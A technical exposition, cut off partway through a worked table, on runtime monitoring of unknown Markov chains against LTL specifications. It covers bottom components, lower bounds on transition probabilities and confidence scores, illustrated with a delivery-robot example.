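# Monitoring stochastic and learned systems against temporal-logic specifications when the transition probabilities are unknown

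## What does it mean to monitor a random system against a temporal specification?

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A monitor, usually a small program beside the system, reads the system's behaviour one step at a time and reports whether it meets a specification. Model checking, which is more exhaustive, examines every behaviour that a complete model of the system allows. A monitor checks a single execution and doesn't need a model, so it also suits systems that engineers can only observe from outside, as Bollig notes in *Runtime Verification* (2026). However, a monitor only ever observes a finite part of an execution that may go on for ever. The infinite execution is called the run, and the finite part observed so far is called the trace.

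For example, a delivery robot might move partly at random among four states: in the hall, at its charging dock, in the lift, or jammed against the lift door. Nobody knows the probabilities. Its owner wants it to keep returning to the dock for as long as it runs. It may cycle between the hall and the dock, or it may shuttle between the lift and the jam, perhaps forever. After an hour of observation, can a monitor assess whether this run will meet the owner's requirement, which depends on everything the robot does afterward?

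### Statements about infinite runs

Engineers commonly write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. A formula combines basic statements about a single state, such as *dock* ("the robot is at the dock"), using "not" (¬), "and", "or" and temporal operators. X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q, "p until q", means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. F p, "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later step. G p, "always p", means that p holds now and at every later step.

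Nesting the last two operators gives the formulas that cause most of the difficulty. GF p means that after every step there is a later step at which p holds, so p holds infinitely often. FG p means that from some point on p always holds. A robot that alternates forever between hall and dock satisfies GF dock but violates FG dock, because it keeps leaving the dock. The negation of GF dock is FG ¬dock, which means that from some point on the robot is never at the dock.

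A bad prefix is a finite trace after which no continuation can satisfy the property, and a good prefix is one after which every continuation satisfies it. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix. For example, any finite trace containing a jam is a bad prefix for G ¬jam. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. F dock and GF dock are both liveness properties, but a monitor can confirm only F dock, which holds as soon as the robot visits the dock. GF dock has no good prefixes because the robot may never return to the dock, however many times it has visited.

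| Formula | Meaning for the robot | Can some trace refute it? | Can some trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬jam | it never jams | yes | no |
| F dock | it docks at least once | no | yes |
| ¬lift U dock | it docks, and does not enter the lift before that | yes | yes |
| GF dock | it docks infinitely often | no | no |
| FG ¬jam | from some point on it never jams | no | no |

Real specifications often combine safety and liveness requirements. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, machine-checked proof. If the owner requires that the robot never jam and that it dock infinitely often, a monitor can raise the alarm at the first jam, but it can never confirm that the robot meets the whole specification.

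### The three-valued monitor and its limit

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* turned good and bad prefixes into a standard monitor design. The monitor gives one of three verdicts: true if the trace is a good prefix, false if it is a bad prefix, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is a C++ program that may start a thread before it has finished initialising the resources the thread needs. The specification is ¬spawn U init. The verdict is inconclusive until one of the two events occurs. It then becomes false if *spawn* came first or true if *init* did, whatever happens later.

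The construction works for any LTL formula. It translates the formula and its negation into automata that read infinite sequences, and in each automaton it marks the states from which at least one infinite continuation would be accepted. The monitor follows the trace through both automata at once. It returns false when no marked state remains in the formula's automaton, because the formula can no longer be satisfied, and true when none remains in the negation's automaton. It gives each verdict at the earliest possible step, and Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false never changes afterwards. In the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the monitors were small in practice.

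The limit appeared when Bauer and colleagues tried the method on a well-known collection of specification patterns, which Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had drawn from a survey of real projects. For 43 of the collection's 97 usable LTL formulas, the monitor shrank to a single state that outputs "inconclusive" on every trace. This group includes ordinary requirements such as G(request → F answer), "every request eventually gets an answer", which is a natural requirement for a server. Amjad and colleagues show that no trace decides this formula, because one can continue any trace with answers for ever, which satisfies it, or with unanswered requests for ever, which violates it.

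An inconclusive verdict may still be resolved later. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of p U q after a trace in which only p has held, where the next step may settle the formula. A trace that no finite continuation can turn into a good or a bad prefix is called an ugly prefix. Bauer and colleagues count a formula as monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. GF dock is not monitorable, because every trace is an ugly prefix from the first step. X p ∨ GF p is not monitorable either, but only some of its traces are ugly prefixes. If p holds at the second step, the formula is satisfied at once. Otherwise only GF p remains, which no finite trace can settle.

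For a safety property, it makes some sense to treat a long wait without a verdict as a sign that the run satisfies the property, because a run that never produces a bad prefix does satisfy it. Bauer and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for other properties, even among monitorable formulas. Under ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, the monitor never reaches a verdict on a run with p alone at every step or on a run with q alone at every step, although the first run satisfies the formula and the second violates it.

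Other researchers have changed the set of verdicts to get more information from inconclusive cases. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split "inconclusive" in two, according to whether the formula will possibly hold or possibly fail. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) grade "always p" by whether p holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. If a drone wobbles at take-off and then steadies, an ordinary monitor for "always stable" stays at false, whereas theirs can refine its verdict to a partial satisfaction. All 97 formulas become monitorable in this graded sense. For GF dock, however, the gain is slight, because under their definitions a finite trace can establish at most that the robot has docked at least once.

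The obstacle is what a monitor can assume about the future. If the system is a complete black box, the monitor cannot rule out or discount any continuation, including the one in which the robot leaves the dock on its thousandth visit and never returns. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) gets around this by assuming that the system, though still unknown, is finite and random, and that the monitor can recognise a state it has met before. Some continuations then have probability zero, so the monitor can ignore them.

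### Markov chains and bottom components

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a probability for each possible starting state, and, for every pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′. The probabilities of moves from each state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system got there. The probability of a trace is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probabilities of the moves in it.

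Here are three chains that the robot might be following. In each, it starts its shift in the hall with probability 0.9 and in the lift with probability 0.1. It always goes from dock to hall and from jam to lift. It goes from hall to dock and from lift to jam except when it makes one of the rare moves in the second column.

| Chain | Rare moves | Bottom components | Probability that a run satisfies GF dock |
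|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | none | {hall, dock} and {lift, jam} | 0.9 |
| One-way | hall to lift, 0.01 | {lift, jam} | 0 |
| Two-way | hall to lift, 0.01; lift to hall, 0.01 | {hall, dock, lift, jam} | 1 |

A bottom component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the system can never leave. In the one-way chain, the hall and dock can reach each other, but they are not a bottom component because one move in a hundred from the hall leads into the lift, from which the system cannot return.

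Almost every run of a finite chain ends up in a bottom component. Suppose the chain has n states and let p be its smallest positive transition probability. From every state, some path of at most n steps leads into a bottom component, and the system follows that path with probability at least pⁿ. The chance of still being outside after n steps is therefore at most 1 − pⁿ, and after kn steps at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Inside the component, each state can reach every other within n steps, so by the same reasoning the chance of missing a particular state for kn steps, counted from any point in the run, also shrinks to zero. With probability 1, then, a run enters a bottom component, visits every state in it infinitely often, and takes every transition in it infinitely often.

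We say "almost every" because there are exceptions. In the two-way chain, the robot could move back and forth between lift and jam forever, since every move in that run is possible. But the robot would have to go from lift to jam every time, with a 0.99 chance each time, and the product 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × … is zero. Such runs were enough to keep the three-valued monitor inconclusive, but they don't affect the probability that the specification holds.

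The argument needs only that p is positive. A monitor that judges from a finite trace also needs a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and docks fifty times in a row. This is certain in the separate chain, where the run satisfies GF dock. In the one-way chain it still has probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.6, even though the run will almost surely end up moving between lift and jam. Fifty dockings are therefore weak evidence that the move from hall to lift does not exist.

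The reasoning also depends on Esparza and colleagues' assumption that the monitor sees the system's full state. Bauer and colleagues had warned that a monitor usually reads only a few variables, so seeing the same values twice does not prove that the system has returned to the same state. Systems with hidden states need separate methods.

### The product chain

For GF dock, it is enough to check whether the bottom component contains the dock. Other formulas depend on what happened earlier in the run, which the robot's state does not record, so we run an automaton alongside the robot to keep track of it.

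The usual choice is a deterministic Rabin automaton. It has finitely many states, including one starting state, and its current state and the label it reads determine its next state. A label is the set of basic statements true of the system's state. The automaton also has a list of pairs (I, J) of sets of its states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in I infinitely often and every state in J only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind, though the number of states can again be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

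Two automaton states, *docked* and *away*, are enough for GF dock. The automaton starts in *away*, moves to *docked* whenever it reads that the robot is at the dock, and moves to *away* otherwise. It has one pair, with I = {docked} and J empty. Adding *away* to J makes the same automaton recognise FG dock.

The product chain is the robot's Markov chain and the automaton in step. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a system state and an automaton state. It moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, s′) if q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q on reading the label of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. Because the automaton is deterministic, it adds no choices of its own, and the transition probabilities carry over unchanged. For the robot under GF dock the reachable product states are (hall, away), (dock, docked), (lift, away) and (jam, away), one for each state of the robot.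 (Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, lets the automaton read the label of the state just left. That changes which pairs occur and leaves the set of satisfying runs as it was.)

The product chain is needed for ¬lift U dock, which requires the robot to dock before it first enters the lift. The automaton now has three states, *waiting*, *met* and *broken*, and the single pair has I = {met} and J empty. In the one-way chain, almost every run ends up in the only bottom component, {lift, jam}, whether or not the robot docked first, so reaching that component does not determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The product chain has two bottom components, {(lift, met), (jam, met)} and {(lift, broken), (jam, broken)}. A run reaches the first with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

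A bottom component of the product chain is good if, for some pair (I, J), it contains an automaton state from I and none from J. Otherwise it is bad. Almost every run that enters a bottom component stays there and visits all of its states infinitely often. Acceptance depends only on which automaton states recur forever, and these are exactly the ones in the component. So almost all runs that enter a good component satisfy the specification and almost all that enter a bad one violate it, whatever the exact probabilities inside. The monitor therefore only has to identify the finite set of states that makes up the component. For GF dock, {(hall, away), (dock, docked)} is good if it is a bottom component, and {(lift, away), (jam, away)} is bad if it is one.

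### Three different questions

Each run of a random system either satisfies the specification or does not. The probability of satisfaction is a property of the system, taken over all the runs it might produce. In the separate chain, GF dock has probability 0.9, and a run satisfies it if it began in the hall but not if it began in the lift. Statistical model checking estimates this probability from many sampled runs, and Fischer distinguishes it from monitoring a single trace on the same grounds.

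An operator deciding whether to stop the robot also needs to know the immediate risk, for example the probability of a jam within the next two moves. In the one-way chain, this probability is 0 at the dock, 0.01 in the hall and 1 in the lift, but the long-run outlook is equally bad from all three, since almost every run eventually leaves the dock for good. In the two-way chain, a robot in the lift has a 0.99 probability of a jam within two moves, yet it will almost surely return to the dock infinitely often. The operator therefore cannot use a verdict on GF dock to decide whether to stop the robot now, or treat a low current risk as evidence that the specification will hold.

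A monitor could combine these questions by reporting the probability that the run will satisfy the specification, given the trace so far. The monitor can compute this probability if the chain is known. Otherwise, the probability is defined only relative to a prior distribution over chains, so someone would have to decide in advance how likely the separate, one-way and two-way chains are. Fischer rejects this approach because engineers design their systems rather than draw them at random from a set. The objection is weaker for a manufacturer with records of several hundred similar robots, who may know quite well how often each fault occurs. It seems right for a new system with no such history, and a monitor's confidence in its verdict must then mean something other than the probability that the specification will hold.

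## Why does a monitor need a lower bound on the transition probabilities?

Suppose the robot has spent its whole shift so far moving between the lift and the jam, and has left the lift k times. If {lift, jam} is a bottom component, the robot will never dock and the run violates GF dock. But the lift may also have an exit to the hall, which the robot takes with some small probability c and hasn't taken yet. The robot will then almost surely take the exit eventually, and if the rest of the system works as in the two-way chain, it will dock infinitely often.

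### The exit that has not appeared yet

Without the exit, the robot always goes from the lift to the jam, so k such moves in a row have probability 1, compared with (1 − c)ᵏ if the exit exists. The trace is therefore 1/(1 − c)ᵏ times as likely without the exit, and this ratio measures the evidence against the exit. After 1,000 departures from the lift, the ratio is about 23,000 for c = 0.01, but only 2.7 for c = 0.001 and 1.01 for c = 0.00001. For any fixed k, the ratio tends to 1 as c tends to 0.

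Fischer shows that the same thing happens in general. He starts from the chain that best fits the trace, adds an escape with probability c from the least-visited state of its bottom component, and scales down that state's other transition probabilities. If c can be any positive number, some chain with an escape fits the trace almost as well as the best-fitting chain.

For any fixed c, the evidence grows without limit, so an engineer who knew c could work out how long to watch. When c is unknown, the engineer can never tell whether k is large enough, however long they watch.

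Given the trace so far, the probability that the run satisfies GF dock is 0 if c = 0 and 1 if c is positive, however small. The size of c affects only the delay, since the robot needs 1/c departures on average to find the exit. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a run appears stuck between two states. One hidden exit, however improbable, would raise the overall probability of reaching the target state from 0.5 to 1.

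Questions with a deadline are easier for this reason. The chance that the robot finds the exit during its next ten departures is at most 10c, so an exit too rare to detect has little effect on the answer. The same exit determines whether the robot satisfies GF dock, because that formula has no deadline.

Without a lower bound on the transition probabilities, Fischer's monitor can still derive a verdict from the observed transitions alone, and the verdict is eventually correct with probability 1. But nobody can tell when it has become correct, and the monitor needs the bound to attach a confidence score to the verdict.

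### How many visits make a missed exit unlikely

Daca and colleagues assume a known positive lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every transition that can occur. The exit from the lift then either doesn't exist or has probability at least p_min.

They call a set of states the candidate if, from the transitions seen so far, it looks like the bottom component that the run has entered. Here I = {lift, jam} becomes the candidate as soon as the robot has gone from one to the other and back. The candidate's strength is the smallest number of times the run has left any one of its states since the candidate appeared, while staying inside the candidate. If the run has left one state a thousand times and another only three times, the strength is 3.

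If a set of states is not a bottom component, the probability that it reaches strength k as a candidate is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. At least one state in such a set has a transition that leaves the set. To reach strength k, the run must leave that state k times without taking this transition. Each time, it avoids the transition with probability at most 1 − p_min, and because the system is a Markov chain, earlier departures don't affect later ones. Any state in the set could be the one with the exit, so the monitor has to wait until the run has left every state at least k times.

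To bring the bound to 1%, k must be at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p_min), which is roughly 4.6/p_min when p_min is small. The last column below assumes the robot makes one round trip between lift and jam every minute.

| p_min | Visits to each state for 1% | Visits to each state for 0.1% | Time for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 66 | 44 minutes |
| 0.01 | 459 | 688 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 3.2 days |
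| 0.000001 | about 4.6 million | about 6.9 million | about 8.8 years |

Reducing the error tenfold takes only 50% more visits, whereas a p_min ten times smaller takes ten times as many. Reading the robot's state more often does not help. If an exit opens at a constant rate while the robot stands in the lift, taking sixty readings a minute instead of one gives sixty times as many chances to see it, but each reading is about a sixtieth as likely to do so.

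The 1% is the chance of missing an exit if there is one. When Daca and colleagues introduce the idea, they describe it as the probability that the set is a bottom component. Their lemma doesn't support that stronger statement, which would again require a prior distribution over chains. The lemma also covers only one candidate. A run may pass through several false candidates before it reaches a bottom component, so limiting the monitor's overall error requires more visits for each new candidate than for the one before.

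The number of states in the system does not appear in (1 − p_min)ᵏ. An earlier method by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues used p_min and the number of states |S| to fix a sufficient length for every run in advance. In the worst case the run has to follow one particular path through all the states, with probability p_min at each move, so the required length is of order (1/p_min)^|S|. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give an explicit bound of this kind:

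2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

After at least this many steps, the probability that a run has visited every state of some bottom component twice is at least 1 − ε. For the four-state robot, with p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 4.2 billion steps. A robot that alternates between lift and jam leaves each of them 459 times in 918 steps.

This comparison somewhat favors the monitor, because the count of 918 steps starts only once the robot is in the candidate, and because the robot visits both states equally often. In a large component, a run may visit some states very rarely. Daca and colleagues bound the expected time to get from one state of a bottom component to another by a quantity of order B/p_min^B, where B is the number of states in the component. The growth is therefore still exponential, but in the size of the component rather than the size of the whole chain.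 This often makes a large difference in practice. One of their test models, a communication protocol, has 4.5 million states, but each of its bottom components has only one. Analyses with fixed run lengths exceeded their 15-minute limit even on the smallest models.

### Which knowledge is enough for which specification

Daca and colleagues compared the knowledge that different methods of statistical model checking require. These methods sample many runs, but for each run they must determine, as a monitor must, when a finite trace is long enough. The table below follows their comparison and adds the use of topology (the graph of possible transitions, without their probabilities) for general LTL formulas.

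| Knowledge of the chain | Specifications covered | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | those with a deadline, such as "docks within 1,000 steps" | every run settles the matter by the deadline |
| p_min | all LTL formulas, and long-run averages | it limits the chance of missing an exit |
| p_min and number of states | all LTL formulas | it gives a sufficient run length in advance |
| Second eigenvalue | "eventually" and "until" without a deadline | it shows how quickly the chain settles down |
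| Topology | all LTL formulas | one can compute the bottom components directly |

If the chain's topology is known, the monitor doesn't need p_min. It can detect a bottom component of the product chain as soon as the run enters it, and the verdict is then correct with probability 1, whatever the transition probabilities are. In an unknown chain, the missing information is which transitions have probability zero. With a known p_min, the monitor can infer that a transition has probability zero after repeatedly failing to observe it.

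Topology is hard to use when the graph is large. Arora and Rao (2019), in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*, sample a run until it either shows whether the formula holds or arrives at a state that can reach only about √n of the chain's n states. They then calculate the remaining probability exactly on that small part. This reduces sampling, but they acknowledge that it requires writing out the whole chain.

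The second eigenvalue is harder to obtain, because computing it is as hard as the original verification problem. The largest eigenvalue of the transition probability matrix is 1, and the second largest, λ, determines how fast the chain approaches its long-run behaviour. Håkan Younes and colleagues stop each sampled run with a small fixed probability at every step. Their method works only if that probability is at most 1 − λ, and its guarantee holds only in the limit. Daca and colleagues tried the method on a family of chains in which 1 − λ shrinks exponentially with the number of states. On a chain of 41 states, a stopping probability of one in a thousand was too high, and the method returned a wrong answer.

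Of the options that cover all of LTL, p_min requires the least knowledge of the system. It is a single number, and one can often obtain it when the system's graph is unknown or too large to store.

### The same obstacle in learning theory

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem. They study an agent that acts in a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that the transition probabilities also depend on an action the agent chooses at each step. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from sampled transitions. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible probability of satisfying the specification. The number of samples may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

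Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula can meet this standard if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. X dock meets the standard, but GF dock, F dock and G ¬jam do not. A three-valued monitor can still confirm F dock when the robot docks and refute G ¬jam when it jams. The learner's task is harder because it depends on how its policy performs over all runs, including those in which the deciding event never happens.

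The proof uses two processes in which an agent starts in a state g and has two actions, each of which keeps it in g with probability 1 − p. In one process, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent sees a move out of g, it cannot tell the processes apart and can only guess which action leads to the goal. The probability that N samples include such a move is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both processes, the agent therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, which grows without limit as p shrinks.

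For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this comes to at least 390 samples, compared with the 459 visits that are enough for a candidate. The two tasks differ, but the similar numbers suggest that the monitor's count is close to the minimum the problem requires.

Yang and colleagues then extend the argument to every formula that can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For example, a run that alternates between hall and dock forever satisfies GF dock, but after any number of repetitions the run could switch to lift and jam forever and violate it. Every formula outside the learnable class has such a run, or one that violates the formula but could switch to satisfying it. One can therefore build a process in which an unseen transition of probability p decides the outcome. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a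 good policy rose towards 1 as the samples increased, but it took many more samples when p was small. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell from the number of samples how likely the learned policy is to be good.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar result for safety specifications and attributes it to a lack of robustness. It describes a process in which one policy stays safe with probability 1. If the probability of staying in a safe state falls from 1 to 1 − δ, for any δ > 0, the best policy for the altered process has probability 0 of staying safe in the original one. The robot's lift has the same jump between c = 0 and c > 0. Discounted rewards, which are more common in reinforcement learning, have no such jump because events far in the future hardly count.

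The obstacle remains even when there are no actions to choose, as in monitoring. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) fix the policy, which turns the process into a Markov chain, and ask whether samples can certify that the chain reaches a target with probability 1. Their certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. Without further knowledge, no algorithm can learn such a certificate with a guarantee based only on the size of the process and δ. Nor can any algorithm check a certificate it is given, since samples from a chain with one rare transition towards the target may look exactly like samples from a chain without it.

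A known p_min makes the certificate learnable, but the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with D, the largest number of steps that separates any state from the target. They leave open whether this exponential growth is necessary. The monitor's 459 visits involve no such exponent because the monitor only has to determine whether the states it keeps visiting have an exit, whereas the certificate must account for every path to the target.

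Perez and colleagues obtained a positive result for all LTL formulas by assuming that the ε-recurrence time T is known, rather than p_min. T is the number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of some bottom component twice. With T known, a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions is enough, and the algorithm doesn't need the topology. If T is unknown, the formula given earlier bounds it from p_min and |S|, but very loosely. In their grid example with 12 product states, T is 19, while the formula gives about 22 billion for p_min = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. A tight value of T is far more useful than p_min, but it is hard to see how an engineer would know T for a system whose transition probabilities are unknown.

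Another way to avoid needing a lower bound is to weaken the goal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for policies that become optimal only in the limit. Yang and colleagues list other options: specifications that can be decided in a fixed number of steps, guarantees that may turn out to be empty, and temporal operators with a weaker meaning.

The robot's owner might therefore replace GF dock with "never go more than 100 steps without docking", which a finite trace can refute. This is a different requirement, though it may well be the one the owner cares about. In the two-way chain, each time the robot enters the lift, it has a probability of about 0.6 of staying between lift and jam for another 100 steps. Almost every run satisfies GF dock but eventually breaks the deadline, and a longer deadline would only delay this.

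### Where the bound comes from and what an error costs

Daca and colleagues point out that any number below the true minimum transition probability is a valid bound, and they name several places to find one. In a model written for the verification tool PRISM, the probabilities appear in the source code, so one can read off the smallest without constructing millions of states. In chemical reaction systems, researchers usually know bounds on the reaction rates. For the robot, the bound might come from the design. If its software picks one of ten routes with equal probability, each choice has probability 0.1. Mechanical faults are harder to bound, because p_min must also be no larger than the probability of the rarest fault that the chain includes.

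A large system doesn't necessarily have a small p_min. In Daca and colleagues' tests, p_min stayed at 0.0078 as a model of Bluetooth communication grew from 149,000 states to more than 569,000. But p_min can fall quickly when many parts make random choices in the same step. In their model of Herman's protocol, 21 processes in a ring each toss a coin at every step, so a particular combination of results has a probability of about one in two million. A monitor would need nearly ten million visits to each state to reduce the chance of missing such a transition to 1%. Probabilities multiply in the same way when an operator monitors a whole fleet of robots as one system.

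Records of past runs can't supply p_min on their own, because the smallest frequency in them covers only transitions that occurred. They can support a weaker claim. If an exit from the lift had probability above about 4.6/k, a robot would have less than a 1% chance of leaving the lift k times without using that exit. This may reassure an operator about the next few departures, but it doesn't settle whether GF dock holds.

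A bound that is too low costs only time. If the true minimum is 0.01 and the engineer assumes 0.001, the monitor waits for 4,603 visits where 459 would have been enough. A bound that is too high makes the stated error wrong. Suppose the engineer assumes 0.01 and the monitor accepts the candidate after 459 visits:

| True probability of the exit | Chance that 459 visits miss it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
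| 0.005 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 96% |

Demanding a smaller error does little to fix this. After 688 visits, the monitor's stated error bound is 0.1%, but it still has about a 50% chance of missing an exit of probability 0.001. That chance falls to 1% after 4,603 visits, when the formula with p_min = 0.01 gives an error of about 10⁻²⁰. Very small stated errors therefore reflect the assumed p_min more than the monitor's observations.

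The mistake is most dangerous when the robot seems to be working well. A robot that has gone back and forth between hall and dock 459 times looks as if it will keep docking forever. But if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each trip of turning into the lift and never returning, it had a 63% chance of producing this record. Once it enters the lift, the monitor can drop the old candidate and eventually correct its verdict, but by then an operator may have relied on the wrong verdict for days.

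## How does a monitor reach a verdict and a confidence from one run?

Given a valid p_min, a single run can support a verdict and a measure of the evidence for it. Vincent Fischer and Javier Esparza developed a monitor that does this and presented it at RV25, the 2025 conference on runtime verification. At each step, the monitor reads the system's state and updates the specification's automaton, which lets it track the current state of the product chain without constructing that chain. It then builds a separate Markov chain from the product states visited so far and bases its verdict on whether that chain's runs satisfy the specification.

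### The chain induced by the trace

Suppose the specification is GF dock and the monitor has observed this trace:

hall, dock, hall, dock, hall, lift, jam, lift, jam.

For the specification GF dock, each robot state occurs with only one automaton state, so the robot state alone identifies the product state.

The induced chain contains exactly the states and moves that occur in the trace. It starts in the trace's first state, and it gives each move the frequency with which the trace made it. If c(r, s) is the number of times the trace goes from r to s, the induced chain moves from r to s with probability

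c(r, s) / (number of times the trace leaves r).

The robot has left the hall three times, twice for the dock and once for the lift, so these moves get probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The moves from dock to hall, from lift to jam and from jam to lift each get probability 1, because the robot has made no other moves from those states.

The likelihood of a chain is the probability it gives to the observed trace, and no chain has a higher likelihood than the induced chain. To see why, consider a chain that allows some move out of a visited state that the trace never makes. Shifting that move's probability to a move that the trace does make from the same state would raise the likelihood, so a best-fitting chain has no such unseen moves. What remains is to choose probabilities for the observed moves. The likelihood is the product of P(r, s) raised to the power c(r, s), over all pairs of states. The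 only constraint is that the probabilities out of each state add up to 1, so one can treat each state separately. For a state r, one maximises

Σ c(r, s) · log P(r, s), summed over all s,

subject to that constraint. At the maximum, by the method of Lagrange multipliers, the ratio c(r, s)/P(r, s) is the same for every s, which makes the probabilities proportional to the counts. For the hall, if p is the probability of going to the dock, the likelihood is p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3.

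The induced chain gives the trace a probability of 4/27, or about 0.148. The one-way chain, in which the robot goes from hall to lift only once in a hundred departures, gives it 0.9 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 0.009. So even if the robot follows the one-way chain, the induced chain fits this trace about 17 times better, because it treats a rare move as a common one. That makes it a poor estimate of how often the robot takes the lift. But that frequency doesn't affect the verdict, which depends only on the states the run could still reach through moves already observed.

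### Why the induced chain always gives a clear answer

The monitor can give a yes-or-no verdict without a threshold because, once the trace has brought the induced chain to its current state, the probability that the run satisfies the specification is always exactly 0 or exactly 1. In other chains this probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a verdict would require a threshold. In the separate chain, for example, the probability of satisfying GF dock is 0.9.

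The proof groups the visited states into components, where two states belong to the same component if each can reach the other through observed moves. For any two components, the trace visited one of them after its last visit to the other, so observed moves lead from the one it left first to the one it visited later. The components therefore form a line that ends with the one containing the current state. No observed move leaves this last component, because any such move would lead to a component from which the run could get back, and the two would then be one. The induced chain thus has a single bottom component, and the run is already inside it.

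As in any product chain, almost every continuation in the induced chain then satisfies the specification if this component is good under the Rabin condition and violates it if the component is bad. In the example, the bottom component is {lift, jam}, which never puts the automaton in the state *docked*, so the verdict on GF dock is false. After the first three states (hall, dock, hall), the component was {hall, dock} and the verdict was true. The verdict on FG dock would have been false at that point, because the automaton state *away* recurs and belongs to J.

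The bottom component of the induced chain is the candidate described earlier. The argument that it exists requires the trace to have left the current state at least once. If the current state is new, the monitor has observed no moves out of it from which to estimate probabilities, so it returns "inconclusive". A state can be new only once, so in a finite product chain the monitor returns this verdict at most as many times as there are states. In a system with millions of states that seldom repeats itself, the inconclusive verdicts may still continue for a long time, and in an infinite system they may never stop.

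Before any of this, the monitor checks whether the trace is already a good or a bad prefix. If so, it gives the three-valued monitor's verdict, which is final. For ¬lift U dock, this happens as soon as the robot enters the dock or the lift. The new monitor therefore keeps every verdict the three-valued monitor gives and adds verdicts only where that monitor has none.

These added verdicts can change. Once the run has entered a bottom component of the real product chain, visited all of its states and returned to the state where it entered, the observed moves connect the whole component. The candidate is then the true bottom component, and the verdict stays correct from that point on. But the trace doesn't show when this has happened. The robot's first "true" came after three observations and a single round trip, and an operator needs some way to tell this verdict from one based on a thousand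 round trips.

### The confidence score

Esparza and Fischer measure the evidence with a likelihood ratio, a standard tool for comparing two hypotheses. Suppose the verdict is true. (If it is false, the same reasoning applies to the negation of the specification.) Divide all chains whose positive transition probabilities are at least p_min into two groups. In one group, almost every run that continues the trace satisfies the specification, so the verdict is correct with probability 1. In the other group, the specification fails with positive probability, so the verdict could be wrong. The confidence score is

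(likelihood of the induced chain) / (highest likelihood of any chain in which the verdict could be wrong).

If the score is 10, the trace is at least ten times as probable under the induced chain as under any chain for which the verdict could be wrong. This does not make the odds ten to one in favour of the verdict, since calculating those odds would require a prior distribution over chains. The score is infinite for verdicts that the three-valued monitor would also give. Esparza and Fischer also set it to infinity for "inconclusive", where it has no meaning.

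The monitor can't compute the denominator by trying every chain, so it uses a lower bound on the score. Any chain M that gives the trace a positive probability, and in which the verdict could be wrong, must allow every move in the trace. If the candidate were a bottom component of M, the verdict would be correct in M with probability 1. So M has an exit, a transition from some state r in the candidate to a state outside it, with probability x ≥ p_min.

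The trace has never used this exit. Delete it, and divide the probabilities of the other moves from r by 1 − x so that they add up to 1 again. Each departure from r in the trace now becomes more likely by the factor 1/(1 − x), while the rest of the trace is as likely as before. If the trace has left r k times, the altered chain's likelihood is (1/(1 − x))ᵏ times that of M. The induced chain's likelihood is at least as high as the altered chain's, because no chain fits the trace better. Now let m be the smallest number of times the trace has left any state of the candidate. Since x ≥ p_min and k ≥ m, whichever state has the exit,

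confidence score ≥ (1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ.

The monitor reports the number on the right. Its whole calculation for the example looks like this, with p_min = 0.01:

| Step | Robot enters | Components, in order | m | Verdict on GF dock | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall | {hall} | – | inconclusive | – |
| 2 | dock | {hall}, {dock} | – | inconclusive | – |
| 3 | hall | {hall, dock} | 1 | true | 1.01 |
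| 4 | dock | {hall, dock} | 1 | true | 1.01 |
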